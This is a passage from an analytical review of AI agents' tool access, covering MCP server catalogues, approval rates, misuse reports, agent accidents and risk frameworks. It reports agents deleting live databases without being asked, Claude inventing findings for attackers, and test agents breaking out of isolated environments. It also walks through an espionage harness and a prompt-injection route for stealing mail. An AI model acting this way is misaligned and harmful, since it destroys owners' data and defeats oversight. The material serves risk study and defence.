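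- *Stakes*: the model matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Each occupation has a score from 0 to 100, based on a survey that asked workers how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation and money. Scores above 75 count as high stakes and scores below 50 as low.

The stakes score describes the occupation, so it can overstate or understate the stakes of a tool. Medical tools in the catalogue can process images, for example, but they can't authorise prescriptions. A shell may count as medium-stakes because systems administrators use it, although an agent could also use it to empty a bank account.

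Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning checked samples of the labels without seeing the model's answers. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far the people agreed with one another beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement):

| Label | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Broad area of work, by server | 78% | 0.32 |
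| Narrow or general | 72% | 0.3 |

The 72% agreement is only about five percentage points above chance. About 21% of the servers are general, so two people who applied the labels at random in that proportion would agree on 0.79² + 0.21², or about 67%, of servers. The action label is much more reliable, and the study's best-known result depends on it.

### From reading to acting

Action tools grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved tools that can act. Stein attributes the shift mainly to tools that operate a browser or a computer.

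Total monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so downloads of perception tools multiplied even as their share fell. Perception tools also remain the largest group by number, at 51% of published tools against 36% for action tools. General-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of published servers throughout, so their share of downloads grew because of what people chose to install.

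The method of counting affects the percentages. Stein counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If Ana's company installs a server with four tools that read payments and six that change them, the installation adds four perception uses and six action uses, even if her agent only reads payments. On npm, one of the two registries that supplied the figures, the top 1% of servers (13 of them) accounted for 79% of downloads, so a few popular browser tools could produce much of the trend. The trend would still reflect a real change in what developers install, but it would be weak evidence about the thousands of other servers.

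Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service followed with 18% of the tools but only 5% of downloads. The two registries mainly serve programmers, which probably inflates software's share. Software's share was lower on Smithery, which also counts uses of remotely hosted servers. The labels also don't record how people use general tools. If an agent uses a browser tool to pay an invoice, the download still counts as software.

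### Five attributes that widen an action space

Stein names five attributes of tools that expand what agents can do and so increase the possible harm:

1. *Direct impact*: an agent that gains an action tool can change things as well as read them.
2. *Generality*: an agent with a browser can reach far more than an agent with one company's interface.
3. *Task domain*: a tool for trading cryptocurrency has more serious consequences than one for submitting feedback.
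4. *Geography*: if agents in many countries use the same tool, a fault in it can cause harm in all of them.
5. *AI co-authorship*: if coding agents help to write tools, the number of tools no longer depends so much on human effort and may outgrow human oversight.

The first three apply to a single agent. If Ana's agent gets a refund tool, its action space grows immediately. The other two, geography and authorship, concern the whole population of agents, because a refund tool does the same thing whether one country uses it or fifty, and whether a person or a model wrote the code. A regulator worried about many agents failing together has to consider them, but a company assessing its own agent can mostly ignore them.

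Geography also has the weakest data of any attribute. Location figures exist for only 528 servers with action tools, and they come from the IP addresses of the computers that downloaded those servers. The United States accounts for about half of downloads according to the study's results section, but 57% according to its conclusion.

### Watching for agents that can pay

The catalogue was part of a joint project between UK AISI and the Bank of England, and Stein uses payments to show how a regulator could use the catalogue. Claude graded each server's payment abilities from 0 to 4. A level 1 server can only show information, such as past invoices. A level 2 server can create a payment request, a level 3 server can pay through a company such as Stripe, and a level 4 server can pay directly. One level 4 server, for a blockchain called Base, holds the private key to the user's wallet, so an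 agent can send money from the wallet without outside approval.

The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The text describes these as servers that can execute payments, but the chart's caption describes them as servers with any payment tools, so the total may include some that only create payment links. That is about a 34-fold increase, while the number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold, so the count doesn't show that payments became a larger part of what agents can do.

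The catalogue is more useful as an early warning. A server for Coinbase's cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, the official version followed in April, and the company announced a wallet for agents in the middle of the year. A regulator who noticed the first version would have had several months to ask Coinbase about its plans. Stein recommends that officials scan public tools first, then use interviews and usage data to find out who is making payments and how large they are.

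### Servers written with AI help

In January 2025, 6% of new servers showed signs of help from a coding agent in their first month. By February 2026 the share was 62%. Stein looked for four signs in each project's history:

- a credit line that names an agent as co-author of a change
- a settings file for an agent, such as `CLAUDE.md`
- a change submitted from an agent's own account
- a mention of an agent by name in the notes on a change.

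Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if it showed at least one sign of AI help in the project's first 30 days. The time limit was meant to exclude projects that adopted an agent later. By this measure, 28% of all the servers and 36% of the tools had AI help. Claude Code was the most likely agent for 69% of the AI-assisted servers.

The method misses a lot of AI help. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, points out that developers can switch off these traces. Stein also ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on the documentation of 197 projects. Pangram flagged 85, and the four signs appeared in only 24 of them. But the two methods measure different things, since a developer may write the code and have a chatbot write the documentation. The signs can also overstate AI's role, because a settings file shows that someone set up an agent but not how much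 code it wrote.

Part of the rise may come from developers moving from chat windows to coding agents. Pasting code from a chat window in January 2025 left no record that a model wrote it, while giving the same job to a coding agent a year later probably did, though the model might have written just as much of the code in both cases.

Even a perfect count of AI-written servers would be weak evidence that agents build their own tools. A developer might tell Claude Code to write a server for a payment system, then review the result and publish it. In that case the developer noticed the need, decided what the tool should do and chose to release it, and other people will decide whether to install it. The agent wrote the code and perhaps did some of the testing, but may never use the tool. An agent that builds its own tools would have to do everything unprompted, from noticing the need to reusing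 the tool, and public repositories record only who helped to write the code.

The 62% is also ordinary for new software. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much!*, found traces of coding agents in 72% of GitHub projects created after August 2025, compared with 26% of older ones. They included only projects with at least ten stars, 100 saved changes and 5,000 lines of code, and they counted evidence from after the first month too. Although the 72% and the 62% therefore aren't directly comparable, their similarity suggests that MCP servers have followed a general change in how people write software.

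If agents did start building tools for themselves, public repositories might not show it, because an agent can keep a tool in a private folder, as the tool-building agents in Mak and colleagues' office tests did. Stein acknowledges that the monitoring method will stop being useful if agents make their own tools as they need them. Better evidence would come from logs of an agent saving a tool without being told to build anything, then calling it in a later session.

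### What download counts miss

Download counts are a poor measure of use because they can overstate or understate it. A company that starts a fresh virtual machine for every task may download the same server a thousand times a day, while Ana might install one once and use it all year. Stein therefore relies on shares and trends rather than totals, and warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

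Many published servers don't start. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 npm-installed servers from the official MCP registry and tried each one once. Only 48.8% started and answered, while 13.3% needed credentials and 37.5% failed to complete the opening exchange. Some of the failed servers might have worked on a second attempt, and Stein's catalogue comes from different sources, so its failure rate may differ. Still, a count of published tools overstates the number that an agent could use today.

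Package downloads also cover a shrinking part of MCP, because agents can connect to a remote server without installing anything. Between 14 July and 22 August 2026, the share of registered servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7%, according to Afsar. Remote-only servers now outnumber those that users can only install locally. Companies' internal tools don't appear in public records at all. Counts of new projects may also no longer reflect use. In *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) found that MCP repositories on GitHub peaked in March 2026, a month after Stein's data end, yet downloads of MCP's software kits were far higher in November than a year earlier.

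The largest gap in these records is the shell. An agent with a shell can issue a refund without any MCP server by sending a request straight to a payment company's interface. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 28.5 million tool calls from 635,886 sessions in which cloud agents worked on public GitHub projects between May 2025 and September 2026. File operations made up 39.9% of the calls and shell commands 37.4%. Both are built-in tools, so a list of downloaded MCP servers would leave out more than three quarters of the calls. Nearly all the sessions used GitHub's Copilot agent, and all of them involved software projects, so other agents may divide their calls differently.

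### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also examines tool calls. Claude assessed 998,481 of them, chosen at random from those that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's programming interface, along with the surrounding text. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, compared with 90% of Stein's downloads. This is another sign that package registries overrepresent programmers.

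The 0.8% is compatible with Stein's finding that 65% of downloads are for action tools. Editing a file is an action, but a developer can usually restore the old version. Together, the two figures suggest that agents often make changes but seldom make ones that can't be undone.

A small share of calls can still affect a large share of tasks. The sessions that Richards and colleagues collected averaged 45.6 calls. If Anthropic's customers had sessions of that length, and no session contained more than one irreversible call, then 0.8% of calls would affect

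0.008 × 45.6 ≈ 0.36

or 36% of sessions. If a few agents that send bulk email made most of the irreversible calls, the share of sessions would be far lower. Anthropic can't tell which is closer to the truth, because it has no reliable way to group its customers' calls into sessions. It also can't tell real actions from simulated ones, and believes that many of the riskiest calls, such as apparent thefts of data, came from safety tests.

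### Approval on paper and in practice

Three sources from 2026 describe human approval. Anthropic's study covers tool calls. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, based on public information and correspondence with their developers, without testing the agents. For *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) had a model inspect the code of 1,723 open-source applications that call MCP servers, and checked samples by hand.

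| Source | Human approval | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A person appears to be involved in some way in 73% of calls | 0.8% of calls |
| Staufer and colleagues | Command-line agents ask before editing files or running commands; several browser agents ask only before steps such as logins and payments | No rate, but some agents reserve approval for risky steps |
| Majeed and colleagues | 37.2% of applications can hold a call until a person approves it | Not measured |

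The 73% and the 37.2% are compatible because they count different things. Anthropic counts any human involvement, including a person who steers the conversation without approving individual calls. It treats its figure as an upper bound because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Majeed and colleagues count only a step that blocks the call. Many of the applications they studied rely on settings instead, and 77.2% let users switch servers or tools on and off in advance. One in five has neither control, so the model can call any tool it has been given.

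Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Some business agents in the Index start when an email arrives or a database changes, and run without anyone taking part. The Index can't show how well such agents are contained, because Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill. A harness that asks a person only before risky steps must recognise those steps, but 58.8% of the tools on the working servers Afsar studied had no safety annotations, such as a mark for destructive tools.

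People also supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

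A record that a person approved a call is weak evidence that they read the request carefully or would have stopped a bad one. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run an action but reject 39% of the plans it shows them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone proves little. But in an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing approval of each action with an automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

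## What misuse and accident reports show

Anthropic couldn't tell real data thefts from safety tests in its random sample of tool calls, but its reports on misuse start with users its investigators have already caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

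These 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned during the year. Guru and colleagues chose the ones with enough detail to match the user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques, such as disguising a file, by their aims, such as avoiding detection. The accounts produced 13,873 observations of such techniques. This selection favours users who did a lot openly over those who asked one harmful question or hid their purpose well. It also leaves out everyone who used another company's model or ran an open model on a private computer.

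Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known threats, attempts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model that can help with the requested harm; a programmatic interface or coding agent, because these can automate actions |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's part in the operation |

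Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Guru and colleagues add them, so that a zero in one part doesn't erase the other two. Suppose an account gets 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 0 for impact because investigators have found no victim. Multiplication gives a risk of zero, while addition gives 50. Guru and colleagues want to flag such an account because a user who has already built working malicious software may soon use it. The score ranks accounts by how much attention they deserve. Its disadvantage is that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and an account with 60 points isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one with 30.

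Claude graded one component, the user's technical skill, from the user's prompts and tool use. When Guru and colleagues removed it, the top six accounts kept their order and the full ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order), so mistakes in Claude's grading of skill can't have affected the ranking much. But automated classifiers also supply some of the impact points, which this check doesn't cover.

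### Preparing attacks and carrying them out

Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Guru and colleagues found that 69% used Claude to develop attack capabilities, nearly always malicious software, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Those 54 averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique predicted a high score nearly as well. The most common preparatory techniques were about as frequent among the lowest-scoring accounts as among the highest.

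The scoring method probably accounts for some of this difference, because the impact part gives points for real consequences and a user moving through a live network has a real victim. Another user may have taken a finished program away and done more damage with it where Anthropic couldn't see. The distinction is still useful, because a user who only takes code away is using the model as a level 1 assistant and deciding alone what to run, whereas in a live operation the model's output affects someone else's computers within minutes.

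### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without becoming more skilled themselves.

The techniques changed much less than the scores. Searches for user accounts on a target system rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and early-stage work remained dominant. A small change in scores can still move many accounts into the next category if they are close to the boundary. If scores were spread evenly between 35 and 55, with the boundary near the middle, an average rise of 4.5 points would lift another 22.5% of accounts over it, almost exactly the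 reported jump. The real distribution may differ.

Scores could also have risen without any change in what users did. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Their method counts missing evidence as zero, so an investigator who discovers a victim can add up to 30 points to an account whose user did nothing new. Accounts may also have earned more vulnerability points because models became more capable or because users switched from a chat window to a coding agent. Separate figures for each part of the score in each half of the year would show how much these changes contributed. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their sample can't establish this because it was chosen for its level of detail.

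### An espionage campaign with ordinary tools

The attacker labelled GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

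The group used Claude for 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did, and several low-risk accounts used it for more. Across the sample, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (0.27).

GTG-1002 stood out because of its harness. The attackers ran Claude Code on a computer set up for security testing and connected ordinary open-source security programs to it as MCP servers. Their own software divided the campaign into small jobs, assigned them to separate Claude agents and tracked progress over several days. The agents ran the tools, read the results and chose the next step. This is level 4 composition using level 3 connections. It isn't level 5, because people built the framework and most of the tools already existed.

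*From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the security company Irregular, also concludes that the attackers put their effort into connecting familiar tools to the model. Irregular runs tests for Anthropic, so it isn't fully independent. The model did more of the planning here than it did with the Incalmo toolkit, and it used tools that many security testers already have.

People kept the strategic decisions. They chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It gives time ranges for two parts of the operation:

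| Part of the operation | Agent's work | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Measured by time, people did only about 3% to 5% of the work in these examples, if the shorter human times go with the shorter AI times and the longer with the longer. The overall human share of 10% to 20% presumably includes choosing targets and starting each campaign. That share is a rough estimate, because Anthropic inferred it from the volume and pace of requests.

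At these checkpoints, the attacker had to approve the most consequential steps before the agents took them. Companies use much the same kind of approval to keep agents safe, but here it kept the agents working towards the attacker's goals and did nothing to protect the victims.

The agents also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. People had to check the results, and Irregular considers this one of the main practical barriers to a fully autonomous attack. The models involved are more than a year old, so newer ones may need less checking.

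The campaign was hard to detect because each request resembled routine security work. According to Irregular, the signs of an attack appeared only in the sequence of requests, as the agents covered more of a target, confirmed weaknesses and gained deeper access. A monitor that judges one tool call at a time would probably let most of these calls through. Attackers could make detection even harder by splitting the work among several companies' models, so that each company's logs held only part of it. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and no one knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have breached without Claude.

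### What attackers did next

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the arrangement has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. In most of the report's cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the operation, whereas most of the 832 accounts used Claude for preparation. But Anthropic picked the later cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they aren't typical. They show what some attackers can now do, but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

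One of these cases comes close to level 5. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia had agents check whether security products recognised its software. If a product did, the agents changed the software, tested it again and prepared it for use. People designed this cycle of writing, testing, storing and revising a tool, but it ran largely without them. They mainly edited the stored skills that guided the agents. Anthropic says that attackers who work this way can, at least in theory, replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them. Automatic replacement is far more useful to an attacker whose software no longer works because defenders recognise it than stored scripts were to Mak and colleagues' office agents, which could easily rewrite them.

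### Chat users and coding-agent users

GTG-1002 could not have worked this way in a plain chat window. Guru and colleagues report that 80% of the users behind the 832 accounts misused Claude Code, but they found statistically indistinguishable risk profiles among users who had only chat, only the programming interface (API) or only coding agents.

This result is stranger than it looks, because the score gives extra points for the API and for coding agents. Suppose coding-agent accounts receive five more points than chat accounts for their interface. If both groups average 47 points, the chat accounts must have averaged five points more on everything else. Guru and colleagues checked what happened when they left technical skill out of the score. Leaving out the interface points in the same way would show whether chat accounts are more worrying in other respects.

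There may be too few chat accounts to reveal a difference. If 80% of the users misused Claude Code, only about 166 accounts did not, and those include both chat and API users. Failing to find a difference between small groups doesn't establish that they are alike. The selection of accounts could also hide a difference, because a chat user whose few questions left little evidence would not have entered the sample. The chat users in it may therefore be unusually serious attackers.

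A third explanation is that many Claude Code users rarely used its tools to carry out attacks. Since 69% of all the accounts sought help developing attack capabilities, many coding-agent users must have mainly wanted the code. A shell lets an agent run a program, but that adds little danger if the user plans to run the program elsewhere anyway. This explanation fits the finding about lateral movement, where the score depended on what the user did with the model, and it fits GTG-1002, whose tools were ordinary.

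For an investigator ranking accounts that have already broken the rules, then, what a user did with the tools is more informative than whether the user had them. It doesn't follow that tool access leaves the risk of misuse unchanged, because the study includes no harmless accounts. To measure that effect, one would need to know what share of all users have a coding agent. If this share is s, and 80% of the misusers used one, then

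relative risk = (0.8 / s) / (0.2 / (1 − s))

If 80% of all users had a coding agent, those users would be no more likely than others to be among the misusers (a relative risk of 1). If only 20% had one, they would be 16 times as likely. The data on the 832 accounts are compatible with both scenarios. Even a relative risk of 16 wouldn't prove that the tools caused the misuse, since people who already plan to write malicious software may prefer a coding agent because it is better at writing software.

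### Live data deleted by accident

Access has a clearer effect in accidents, because an agent can't delete a database it can't reach. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database, according to Fortune (2025). The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The freeze withdrew the agent's permission to make changes but left it with access to the live database.

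The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, describes a similar deletion in February 2026. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure, when the live infrastructure of the course platform DataTalks.Club was deleted. The deletion reportedly took the platform offline and removed its database and automatic snapshots, putting two and a half years of data at risk. Amazon's cloud service reportedly restored a snapshot later.

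The best-documented case is from April 2026, because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. The customer, PocketOS, makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call. The agent had run into an obstacle during a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

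The hosting company, Railway, gave its account in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway a request to delete the storage volume. The token covered the customer's entire account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to create one in its settings gave it more access than the work needed. Deletions on Railway's website took effect after 48 hours, but deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, were immediate. The backups seemed to be gone too, but Railway recovered all the data.

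Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Abdelwahab says the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, and argues that agents often don't understand how much depends on the systems they change. That may be true, but a careless script with the same token could have done the same damage. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API, which gives customers time to undo a deletion but doesn't make an agent less likely to request one.

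Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which offers only predefined tools and leaves no tokens on the disk, and says that an agent using it can't go rogue. This is true only if the agent has no other way to access Railway. Railway already had safer routes in April, but the agent bypassed them by sending a request directly.

The four-part profile shows how differently the espionage campaign and the PocketOS accident came about:

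| | Espionage agents (Anthropic) | PocketOS agent (Abdelwahab, Computing) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Combined many tools over several days, but sometimes invented results | Could do routine development work, but misjudged a deletion |
| Reach | Target networks, through security tools and stolen credentials | Everything in one customer's hosting account |
| Permission | The attackers allowed the intrusions; the networks' owners did not | The token allowed deletion, though nobody had asked for it |
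| Autonomy | People approved the main stages | The agent deleted the data on its own initiative |

The espionage agents needed skill to get access their victims had tried to block, while the PocketOS agent needed almost none because the access was already on the machine. Tokens with narrower permissions and a way to undo deletions would have prevented or limited the accident, but a victim of espionage can't control which tools the attacker's agent has.

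### How incidents become known

Lemkin and Crane both publicized their own accidents. A company that restores its data from a backup may never tell anyone, so public cases probably overrepresent dramatic losses and owners who are willing to talk about them. There is also no count of similar tasks that went well, so we can't tell from these reports whether three deletions came from a thousand risky tasks or a hundred million.

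Agents under test have also caused harm outside their tests. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be isolated and gained access to other organisations' systems (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026; Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

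Anthropic's disclosure shows how easily an incident can stay hidden. The company started its review only after OpenAI had made its own incident public. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, which it had missed for weeks or months even though it had transcripts of every run it later reviewed. It had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

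Unusually, this disclosure also includes the number of runs reviewed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which an agent could have reached the internet, and the three incidents involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. That rate can't be applied to ordinary work, because the agents were told to break into computers and ran without the usual safeguards against misuse.

Companies also decide how to describe the cause of an incident. In July, Anthropic said its three incidents were closer to a harness and operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. In a later assessment, it described the models' actions as misaligned, though narrow in scope. Someone sorting published incidents into human error and model misbehaviour would have classified these three differently before and after that assessment.

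## How risk frameworks and laws count tool access

Companies and regulators have to judge agents before any harm happens, as well as review incidents afterward. Several rating schemes and legal texts now list tool access as a source of risk.

### From a tool to a harm

How much harm an agent is likely to do depends on how often the model attempts harmful actions, which of them its tools can carry out, whether anyone steps in first, and how much of the damage people can undo. As a rough formula,

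expected harm = sum over possible harmful actions of (chance of an attempt × chance that nobody stops it × damage left after repair)

The agent's tools and permissions determine which actions belong in the sum. Suppose Ana's agent has a refund tool and tries to refund the wrong customer in one task out of 500. The average refund is $200. Ana catches half of the mistakes before the money leaves, and the company later recovers three quarters of the money from the rest, so it loses an average of $50 on each mistake she misses. The expected loss is 0.002 × 0.5 × $50, or 5 cents per task. It would rise to 50 cents if the model made the mistake ten times as often, and removing the refund tool would eliminate it whatever the model's error rate.

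Ana's catch rate is probably too high. Only 13.6% of paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command, and at that rate the loss would be nearly 9 cents. The factors also affect one another, since an agent that hides its mistakes is harder to stop in time.

### Three tools that are worse together

The formula adds up actions, but it is tempting to add up tools instead, by rating each one separately. This can miss the worst case. Take an office agent that can read its user's private mail, read the open web and send messages. To keep the example simple, assume that the mail tool shows only mail from colleagues, and that the web tool reads stored copies of pages without contacting the sites themselves. An outsider who wants to steal mail needs a way to get instructions to the model, private data within the agent's reach, and a way to get the data out:

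| Tools | Outsider's text gets in | Private data in reach | Way out | Can an outsider steal mail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | No | Yes | No | No |
| Web | Yes | No | No | No |
| Messages | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mail and web | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mail and messages | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web and messages | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains a prompt injection meant to steal the user's mail, and the agent obeys 2% of these injections. An agent that reads 50 pages a day, 250 working days a year, will encounter an average of 1.25 such pages and cause 0.025 thefts a year. A company with 1,000 of these agents should expect about 25 thefts a year. A reviewer who rated the three tools separately and added the results would have predicted no thefts.

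Real tools are usually worse than these. An ordinary inbox accepts mail from anyone, so mail and messages are enough by themselves. A web tool that can open any address can also send data out, because an injection can make the agent open an address that contains the stolen text, and the attacker's server will record it. An agent can therefore leak private mail using only tools their providers describe as read-only.

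MCP's authorization rules don't prevent this attack. Each of the three servers checks that the agent has permission to use it, and in this attack the agent has permission to use all three. Only the host handles all three connections, so only the host could detect that text from the mailbox is about to be sent in a message.

### Scoring an agent with ARC

A company with hundreds of agents needs a quicker way to assess risk than working out every attack. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers one for agents that a company builds for itself. A reviewer scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions and assigns it one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels, which run from operator to observer.

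In the table, the "Published" column gives Liu and colleagues' own scores for a typical tool-using agent, such as one that queries databases through MCP. The last two columns give scores based on their rubric's wording for the same agent with read-only tools, first from outside providers and then on the company's own systems, with tightly limited outputs.

| Dimension | What scores 3 | Published | Read-only, outside tools | Read-only, internal tools |
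|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision scope | Enterprise-wide decisions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Action authority | Can execute full transactions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| System reach | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Blast radius | Whole enterprise or the public | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
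| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading effects | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Control authority | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines or infers data across sessions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or external routes | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | | 25 | 23 | 20 |
| **Average** | | 2.08 | 1.92 | 1.67 |
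| **Tier** | | High | High | Medium |

Making the agent read-only lowers two of its scores but leaves it in the high tier. It reaches the medium tier only when its tools no longer connect to outside systems. Keeping a read-only agent in the high tier is defensible, since the office agent could leak mail through read-only tools. A strict reviewer might even give the read-only agent a 3 for reversibility, because nobody can take back a leaked secret.

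But the rule also puts agents that can do very little in the high tier. An agent that only looks up the weather from an outside provider scores 3 for system reach, which is enough to put it in that tier even if every other score is 1. For high-tier agents, Liu and colleagues recommend controls such as third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and say that the board may have to approve the agent.

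Their own example of a payment agent has the opposite problem. Under the rubric, anything with full authority to execute transactions scores 3 for action authority. They describe agents that make purchases and payments, yet they give this one a 1, the score for read-only or advisory tools. Its total of 15 puts it in the medium tier, below the read-only research agent. Correcting that one score to 3 would raise the total to 17 and move the agent to the high tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may interpret the rubric differently, and a difference on one score can be enough to change an agent's tier.

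### Are equal weights justified?

The average gives each dimension the same weight, but the highest score decides the tier, except in borderline cases, which the paper doesn't define. Any score of 3 puts an agent in the high tier, as does the highest autonomy level. Of the remaining agents, those with any score of 2 are medium, and those with only 1s are low. The rule also makes an agent medium if its average is at least 1.5, but no agent can reach that average without a score of 2 or 3.

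Liu and colleagues chose this approach so that many harmless properties couldn't hide a dangerous one. They expect the objection that it is too restrictive, and reply that developers who learn of a serious risk early can build safeguards for it. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, also grade by the worst result. In their example, an old version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses from its context in 0% of trials. After one example of a model doing so, it revealed them in 51%, and after three examples in 84%. The mean of 45% hides how much worse the model did when given examples. The taxonomy reports the worst result with a label showing whether the problem is isolated or widespread. ARC has no such label, so its high tier doesn't distinguish agents with one score of 3 from agents with eight.

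The tier rule still weights the dimensions equally in one respect, because a 3 has the same effect in any of them. An agent that permanently remembers how its user likes emails formatted gets a 3 for persistence, which counts as much as a 3 for an action that nobody can reverse. Equal weights are reasonable for deciding which agents need a closer look, since nobody has the accident data to estimate better ones, and invented weights would give a false impression of precision. But this doesn't justify ranking agents by their total scores, partly because some dimensions overlap. For example, connecting one outside tool can raise the scores for both system reach and data egress.

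A scheme that rates most agents as high-risk also does little to help decide which ones a limited number of reviewers should check. Four of the paper's seven examples are rated high-risk and the other three medium-risk. Even a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept is rated medium-risk.

Two other omissions matter more than the weights. None of the twelve dimensions covers whether strangers can get text into the agent's prompt, although NIST's table of constraints has a separate row for untrusted environments. ARC lists prompt injection among extra factors for coding assistants, but those factors affect the recommended controls, not the tier. The rubric also doesn't account for which model the agent uses, so ARC would give an agent the same score whether it was built on the best or the worst model in Gray Swan's tests of cheating.

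### What European law says

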